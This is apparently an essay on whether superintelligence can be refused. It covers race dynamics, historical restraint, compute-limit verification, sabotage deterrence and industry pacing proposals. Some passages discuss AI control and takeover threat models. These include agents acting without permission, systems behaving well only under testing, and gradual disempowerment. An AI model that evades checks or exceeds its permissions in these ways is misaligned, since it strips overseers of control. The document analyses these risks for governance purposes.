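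Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November 2026 that "this path is not inevitable". According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy thinking". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to change course. Wang can hold these views and keep building superintelligence without contradicting himself if he thinks Meta would achieve little by stopping alone.

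Superintelligence may well arrive eventually. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let developers build it on widely available hardware, so even a well-enforced ban might only delay it. But a delay can be very useful. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone builds a superintelligence, it is 99% likely to arrive within 20 years. If rules cut the yearly chance to 2%, it is still certain to arrive eventually, but there is a 67% chance that nobody will have built it after 20 years, and the average wait rises from 5 years to 50. Researchers could use that time to find ways of controlling it, and governments could decide who should be allowed to try building it.

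### Will people build everything they can?

In "The Future of Humanity" (2009), Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He called this the "technological completion conjecture".

Since the conjecture sets no deadline, no amount of restraint so far could refute it. It is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. If people could get cures for diseases from narrow AI systems they can switch off, they wouldn't need a superintelligence for that. A defender could answer that outthinking people is itself an important capability and somebody will want it.

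It is doubtful that every branch of research will continue just because research in general does. People might continue most research indefinitely while blocking one line of work, especially if governments became better at enforcing such a ban. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom himself recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, because the order in which they arrive can matter even if all of them arrive.

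Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, are much more fatalistic. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they compare humanity to a stream that barriers may slow but can't keep from reaching the valley floor. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. For example, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Separate societies also arrive at similar solutions. When Cortés reached Mexico, for example, he found irrigation, currency, tax officials and streets laid out in grids.

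Simultaneous invention is good evidence that it is futile for one inventor to stop alone. If Bell had given up, the world would have got the telephone from Gray. But Bell and Gray never tried to agree not to invent it, so their case doesn't show whether such an agreement would have worked. A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people decided not to invent.

Societies are less alike than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there built carts. The Incas ran a large empire with knotted cords instead of writing. *Human agency at stake* describes a critic of the essay who makes the related point that technological paths diverge and depend on accidents of history.

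Barnett and colleagues discuss technologies that people have refused. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but think it tells us little because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They argue that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but can't forgo it.

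Nuclear weapons only partly fit this rule. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. That is a success for restraint, but the same record would be a failure with superintelligence, because a single builder might be enough to put AI beyond human control.

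Barnett and colleagues' rule applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence gives its builder an advantage, and a system beyond human control might not. They are writing about AI that does people's jobs, where the advantage is much clearer.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that they treat humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. He thinks humanity has been getting better at this, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can already influence which technologies come first. Kulveit may be too hopeful about the trend, but the claim that people will *never* manage to refuse a technology requires ruling out such improvement, which examples from 1876 and 1886 can't do.

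### Competition as a form of selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a better explanation of why technologies seem unavoidable. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), he argues that societies can refuse a useful technology, but those that do tend to lose wars, trade or people to those that adopt it. Eventually, most of the remaining societies will have adopted it, even though nobody forced them to.

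On this account, technology should seem least inevitable where competition is weak. Japan had large numbers of guns in the sixteenth century. Once the Tokugawa shoguns had unified the country and cut most of its foreign contacts, they restricted gunmaking, and Japan did without most advances in firearms for two centuries. American warships ended this isolation in 1853.

Dafoe's mechanism works by rewarding adopters, so it explains the spread of guns and steam engines well, but it explains much less about a machine that would ruin the country that built it. Selection also needs many trials in which some societies adopt a technology, others don't, and people can see who does better, whereas building the first superintelligence might be a single trial.

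The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applies selection to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Biologists expect natural selection wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how much they spread. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that customers don't want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and adds that selection often favours "selfish" traits, meaning those that expand AI's influence at people's expense. An AI can have such traits without selfish intentions. For example, an AI that helps to build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, because it reduces people's control.

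Suppose that 1% of AI agents act without waiting for permission. They serve customers faster, so their number grows by 10% each quarter relative to agents that wait. After about 12 years they will make up half of all agents, without anyone planning it. Now suppose that inspectors remove 10% of them every quarter. The ratio of these agents to those that wait then changes by a factor of $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$ each quarter, so their share slowly shrinks.

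The weakest premise is that selection will favour selfish traits even though people do the selecting. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tamer animals. Customers, companies and inspectors could likewise keep the AI systems that accept correction, but they can select only for what they can see. If some systems behave well only during tests, selection may produce systems that are good at passing tests.

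### Sutton's four steps

Sutton, who hopes that AI will be a worthy successor to humanity, also thinks that succession is bound to happen. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
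4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI, or to people whose abilities AI has enhanced. In the second case, people might remain in charge.

Sutton is right that nobody runs the world, but people can prohibit one thing without agreeing about how to run it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, despite disagreeing about most other things. Sutton's third step also assumes that no such prohibition will stop researchers from going beyond human-level AI, which is the point in dispute.

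The fourth step is doubtful when applied to people, since heads of government are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. It becomes more plausible as the gap in intelligence grows. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a system gains resources only if people give it access to them. Sutton would need to explain why people would keep giving it access.

### Losing control without a reckless racer

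Kulveit and colleagues give such a reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people hand over decisions to AI one at a time because those who do so outcompete those who don't, and that this can happen even if no developer ignores safety.

Suppose a bank lets AI decide who gets a loan. It makes fewer bad loans than its competitors and answers applicants in seconds, so other banks have to follow. Officials can no longer examine the banks' decisions without AI of their own. They also begin to draft the rules with AI, because the banks are already using it to find loopholes. Eventually hardly anyone at the banks or the ministry understands how the country allocates credit, and an official who wanted to go back to human decisions would face a shortage of loan officers and a banking crisis.

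The same thing could happen to governments more widely. In rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of government revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. A government that collected its money from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politics, and their systems would shape what people read and believe. Each loss of influence would make the others harder to reverse.

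This version avoids the tension between premises 2 and 3, because the bank gains from each decision it hands over to the AI, and the AI still works for the bank at every step. People lose control through the combined effect of these steps, though no single step is a disaster for the person taking it.

The argument that competition makes AI beyond human control unavoidable assumes that nobody can make all the competitors stop at the same point. In the early nineteenth century, British textile mills that employed small children had lower costs than mills that didn't. A kind mill owner could do little alone, but in 1833 Parliament banned most mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban. Governments could also require that a person make the decision for certain loans, arrests or military orders. This would be harder for a government whose companies compete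 with foreign ones that don't face such rules.

Some governments keep listening to their citizens after they stop depending on their taxes. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a well-established democracy when companies found the oil in 1969. If that is why democracy survived there, people should write their rules for AI while governments still depend on their citizens.

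### "If I don't, someone else will"

Belief in inevitability also gives people an excuse. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that someone else will if he doesn't.

Refusing to do a job sometimes makes no difference because someone else will do it. If there are 50 equally good applicants, one person's refusal may change only who gets the salary. This is less often true of people with rare skills or of large companies. If a leading developer quit and its rivals needed three more months to reach the same point, the world would gain three months. Barnett and colleagues say that their only real choice is whether to hasten automation or leave it to others, but if they can hasten it, their choice affects when it happens.

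Even when it is true that someone else would build the system anyway, this excuses very little. A hired killer is a murderer even if the client had another killer ready. At most, the excuse means that refusing wouldn't improve the outcome, and by the same reasoning, neither would joining. Many AI developers argue instead that they would build the system more safely than whoever replaced them. This argument depends on them not being interchangeable with their replacements, so it needs evidence that they are more careful.

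Glover's best-known example shows what happens when everyone reasons this way. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit ate one villager's lunch, he would clearly be harming someone. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers lose their entire lunch, but each bandit says he has made no difference to anyone, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean.

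If ten developers are trying to build superintelligence, each might correctly say that someone else will build it even if they stop. But that is true only because the other nine are still building, and if all ten stopped, it would be false, at least until an eleventh appeared. This argument supports the claim that stopping alone is futile, but not that developers couldn't stop together. A developer who gives it as their only reason for continuing should support an agreement to stop, since the agreement would remove that reason.

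### When people have held back

If people's ability to refuse a technology depends on its appeal, we should sort past cases by what someone stood to gain from going ahead.

| Technology | Gain from going ahead | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, with little money in it yet | Paused some experiments, then continued under safety rules |
| Editing embryos that become babies | Small for most parents, who can screen embryos instead | Mostly refrained, with one known breach |
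| Mirror life | Small and distant | Called for a halt before anyone could make it |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for countries with nuclear weapons | Banned them, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Limited their spread, but did not prevent it |

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume, so the research was delayed rather than refused. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the meeting with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones sometimes do. It points to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.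 The timing of Asilomar was fortunate because Genentech, the first big company in the field, wasn't founded until a year later.

The biologist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His case shows that one person can break a norm without destroying it, since no rush of imitators followed. But a single breach of a norm against building superintelligence might be enough to put AI beyond human control.

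Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards such organisms and stopped. They gave up little money by stopping, but the case resembles superintelligence in one important way, because mirror bacteria would endanger their makers as much as anyone else.

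President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax that leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. The treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet programme is evidence against trusting an unverified promise when the other side sees an advantage in breaking it. It is weaker evidence against agreements with inspections.

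AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for technologies that people resisted despite strong reasons to use them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. All three promised large benefits, and people have held back from each to some degree. But most of these benefits would go to the public as a whole. Infecting volunteers, for example, would not have put a company or army ahead of its rivals. Because the group searched for cases of restraint, its examples can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

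Restraint has worked best when nobody had much to gain by abandoning it. People who expect to control superintelligence see something to gain from it, as with nuclear weapons, while people who don't see it as more like mirror bacteria, which offer little to gain. If the comparison holds, the chances of refusing superintelligence depend heavily on whether the people in charge expect to control it.

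### Racing a rival that was far behind

The wartime atomic project is the best-known example of a race that people felt they couldn't avoid. Scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. Many of the physicists who later worked on the American bomb were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first.

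In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and Germany never attempted anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its physicists didn't even achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago that December. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then, after learning that Germany had no bomb programme to beat. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

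It was reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1939, when underestimating Germany could have meant losing the war. But the fear outlasted the evidence for it, and by the time evidence against it arrived, the Manhattan Project had other purposes, including the war with Japan. Secrecy also drew attention to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet programme.

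### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Today the feared rival is China. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that Washington and Beijing both understand that general AI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks this is mostly wrong about what Chinese leaders want. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that American actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

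In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect general AI soon, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national priority. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leaders want AI to raise productivity and help the economy rely less on cheap exports.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives further evidence from 2026, but it isn't independent because it draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would need to. The Chinese term for general AI also translates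 more directly as "general-purpose" AI.

China's older plans also look modest. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* says that in 2017 China set a 2030 target for its AI industry of about $190 billion in today's money. A market research firm was already forecasting $155 billion, and its forecast for the United States was higher than China's target. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than the frontier, and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, says that officials care most about wide use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

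By contrast, the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build general AI. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, told a state-backed technology forum in March 2026 that AI's "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year and that developers could already see a practical way to achieve it. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in general AI but not yet in superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers.

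Some official language has also changed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival. This shows that people close to the leadership take superintelligence more seriously than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found, but not that they want to build it first. A government that fears losing control has a reason not to.

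On balance, the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Chinese government's public aims, but less so on Chinese companies. Public documents also can't rule out a secret programme, although one large enough to matter would be hard to hide. Even if China isn't racing, its best models are only months behind the American ones, so if American developers stopped, Chinese developers might still build AI beyond human control by continuing their present work.

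### How belief in a race can create one

The claim that China is racing America in AI has been useful to American companies. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. In January 2025 Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The claim may still be true, but its usefulness to the people making it is a good reason to check it.

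Checking how far behind a rival is may not change people's minds. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up, citing its engineers, its electricity or its data. She answers that of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and that China can't turn its electricity into computing power without advanced chips. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, none had a clear answer.

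Talk of a race also affects China. In 2025 the Trump administration published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules. In a trust dilemma, belief in a race is enough to start one, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

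Something similar happened with missiles. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, reports that in 1957 the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. It had only a handful. The United States sped up its own programme and was soon far ahead. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to close the gap.

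## Can rivals agree to hold back?

The 1963 nuclear test ban covered the atmosphere, space and the sea, where the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could each watch for tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow on one another's territory.

An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would need a limit that developers can recognise, assurance that others are keeping to it, and a response if someone breaks it. If any of these is impossible, premise 4 is true and nobody can bind the rivals to stop.

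"No superintelligence" is a poor limit for rivals to agree on, because inspectors might not recognise a violation until the system existed. Many proposals instead limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such limits imperfect but among the best ways available to identify potentially dangerous models. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, and it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

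In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives an example that limits training to $10^{27}$ FLOP and running an AI to $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. The US government would ask companies to stop training runs above the limit, urge other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. It would respond to a violation by threatening to start racing again.

### Showing enough without showing too much

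Arms races are expensive for everyone, yet states rarely agree to avoid them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no inspection can do both. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, whose government would have shown its enemies how weak it was if it had let inspectors see everything.

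Katzke and Futerman combine this with later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both military and civilian uses. Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell the two uses apart and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general does badly on both counts. The same model might plan a company's deliveries or an army's, and checking what an army does with it would reveal a great deal about that army.

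Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be much easier to inspect. It would need the largest data centres, so it would look unlike most civilian AI development, and nothing in the economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. If a country kept its military AI in other buildings, inspectors could visit the training site without learning much about its army. They add that avoiding a race is so valuable that states should accept some exposure of their secrets.

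This fits a government project on its own site better than today's developers. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same kinds of chips, and many of the same people, to serve customers and to build the next model. Each commercial model may also be a step towards superintelligence. An agreement could create the separation that Katzke and Futerman assume by requiring developers to do their largest training runs at registered sites used for nothing else. But inspectors at those sites would still see the companies' most valuable secrets.

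### Chips, buildings and people

The easiest place to start checking is the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could register each chip at the factory and track who owns it.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty along these lines in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor smaller runs down to $10^{22}$. That ceiling is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to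 keep it at a monitored site. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the treaty can exempt smaller groups of chips.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single cluster of 140,000 H100s could complete a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in about seven months.

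The chips for a very large training run would be hard to hide. To finish a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 H100s, which with their cooling equipment would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as more than 300,000 American homes. The buildings, cooling units and power lines are visible in satellite images. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would need only 290 chips for 100 days, which would fit in an ordinary office building. A stricter limit is therefore harder to check from a distance and requires more intrusive inspections.

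Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers keep a record of each training run, including copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors could pick parts of the record at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. If a developer falsified 5% of the record, checking 60 random parts would catch it 95% of the time. If the trusted computer reported only whether the results matched, the inspectors wouldn't need to take the model away.

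This helps with the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the methods have to work against governments trying to defeat them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) assumes such adversaries and still concludes that states could verify many agreements about AI, although some methods need more development first.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that monitoring equipment can't detect. If a secret project employed 500 people and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. With 50 people, it is only 39%. The chances aren't really independent, though, because people who work in secret share the same loyalties and fear the same punishments. Western governments learned how large the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

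Katzke and Futerman propose combining satellites, auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips. If four methods each had a 40% chance of catching a cheat, and they failed independently, together they would catch 87% of cheats. They would catch far fewer if they shared a weakness, such as covering only the data centres on an official list.

Inspectors also have to catch cheating early, because seven months is plenty of time to respond if they notice in the first week but not if they notice in the last.

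### How long could a limit on computation last?

The biggest difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

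Suppose that building a superintelligence today would take $F$ times as much computation as a treaty allows, and that this requirement halves every $h$ months. It falls to the limit after

$$t = h \log_2 F \text{ months}.$$

| Computation needed today, compared with the limit | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
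| 100 times | 7.8 years | 4.4 years | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 11.6 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |

The last column shows what would happen if AI doubled the pace of this research, which is a reasonable worry given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Making the limit ten times stricter adds only a little over two years at the central estimate. Nobody knows the value of $F$, so governments wouldn't know which row applied.

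A limit might last longer than the table suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations behind this progress and found that most of the gain came from methods that help much more at large scale. Small models had improved far more slowly than the overall figure implies, and a strict treaty would allow only small ones. Testing new methods also takes computation, so a shortage of it would slow the research.

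MIRI's draft treaty deals with the problem by banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to check. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a new idea with pencil and paper. Governments would also have to restrict what scientists may study, which many people would resist. MIRI's team admits that new methods could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if better algorithms made training much cheaper, or if developers learned to spread a large training run across many sites.

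So a limit on computation would probably hold for years rather than decades. That would still be several times longer than any pause the companies have tried, and governments could use the time to develop other checks.

### Sabotage instead of trust

States that can't trust one another might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the great powers. A rival could start by spying, then corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, and finally bomb the data centres. They recommend that states explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres away from cities.

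Deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because nobody has to sign anything or admit inspectors. A state only needs to believe that its rival is watching and would act.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the idea that rivals can deter each other by threatening sabotage in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The comparison with nuclear weapons is its weakest part. A nuclear power can still retaliate after an attack, so it can wait and see. But sabotage works only before the rival finishes, so each side has a reason to act early and on poor evidence. Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can keep copies of its model in several countries, repair a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere.

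The risk of a mistake would also accumulate. If there were a 5% chance each year that one power wrongly concluded that another was about to succeed, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such false alarm within ten years. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a state that had never planned such a project, and that state might retaliate.

Threats would work better alongside an agreement. Inspections would make false alarms less likely, and the threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to comply even if it thought it could win a race. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war could be enough to enforce a treaty once leaders understood the danger. But leaders who underestimate that danger are the most likely to start a race.

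### What the companies have proposed

Developers in the United States could begin with an agreement among themselves or with a law. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on pacing, but did not specify how fast development should go or who should decide.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of capability first appears in a country. It suggests domestic rules could come before international ones, and claims the US government could already require American companies to pace development. A reader of the project's blog objected that no existing law allows this and that passing a new one would take too long. IFP, a think tank, proposes that pacing start only if companies cross a threshold in automating risky AI research. The government would then encourage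 them to move chips and staff to other work, such as putting existing models to use.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" for such research.

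This plan relies on evaluators for assurance. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let them in, but thezvi reports that the companies are not giving them as much access as an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off evidently applies to companies as well as armies.

By 30 November, Amodei wanted a law. His second essay proposes five principles. Anthropic had already backed some of them in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. According to Mynavi News, companies would have to assess the risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. A government agency or licensed auditors would test the models, and the authorities could stop training, internal use or release. The law would guarantee evaluators' access.

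The other two principles concern speed. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait. For the final principle, UA.News explains that Amodei considered limiting the computation companies spend on making AI more capable, but preferred to ban the training and use of models above a certain capability unless they meet a matching safety standard.

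The waiting period would matter most when AI was improving fastest. Suppose AI needs 30 days to turn each new model into a better one, which makes about 12 generations a year. A 90-day wait would cut that to three. If each generation took 180 days, the wait would cut the rate only from two a year to about 1.4. A developer could try to avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to trigger a wait, so the agency would need to add them up.

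thezvi likes most of these principles but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to get around them. A developer could write a risk report that met every requirement and revealed little, and he says that Anthropic already maintains one safety framework for California's law and another that it really uses. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises the opposite worry in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei spends pages on aligning AI, he says, and none on the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

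### Measuring intelligence by guessing words

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, even if it is perfectly aligned, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model is doing.

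This is a striking concession from OpenAI, which is building superintelligence, because it accepts something close to premise 2. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But a limit is only useful if it can be measured well, and OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure, alongside other tests.

Perplexity describes how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, then

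$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is useful because developers can track it throughout training and it tends to improve smoothly as models become more capable.

Companies can't compare their results directly, however, as OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki has acknowledged. Suppose two models both give the word "notebook" a probability of one in four. If one company's software treats the word as a single piece, the perplexity is 4. If another's splits it into "note" and "book", each with a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2, although the models predict the word equally well. The results also depend on the test text. A shared standard could fix both problems, but only if companies submitted their models to the same examiner.

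A more basic problem is that perplexity doesn't show how capable a model is compared with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even small models of that time beat people at predicting the next token, and nobody thought those models were superintelligent. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or planning without making it better at predicting text.

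The proposals differ most in who would enforce them:

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | How it would measure progress | Conflict with antitrust law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of July 2026 | Left open, with US government support | Left open | Small, since it asks governments to act |
| September essay | Evaluators check, and companies set limits with government help | Several possibilities, including capability and computation | Serious if companies set the limits |
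| November essay | A public agency that can stop training and release | Capability levels chosen by the agency | Small, since the law would bind every frontier developer |
| OpenAI's limits | Nobody named | Perplexity and other tests | Serious if companies set the limits |

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes Altman as saying that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Without an enforcer, a company that broke such a limit would face only criticism.

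### Is a slowdown a cartel?

American law makes agreements between competitors risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, including bare promises to produce less, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to slow down together could fall into the first group. Companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each chose its own release dates.

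Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their case relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and an OpenAI executive had confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The consumers allege that the companies made an illegal agreement in public, but don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

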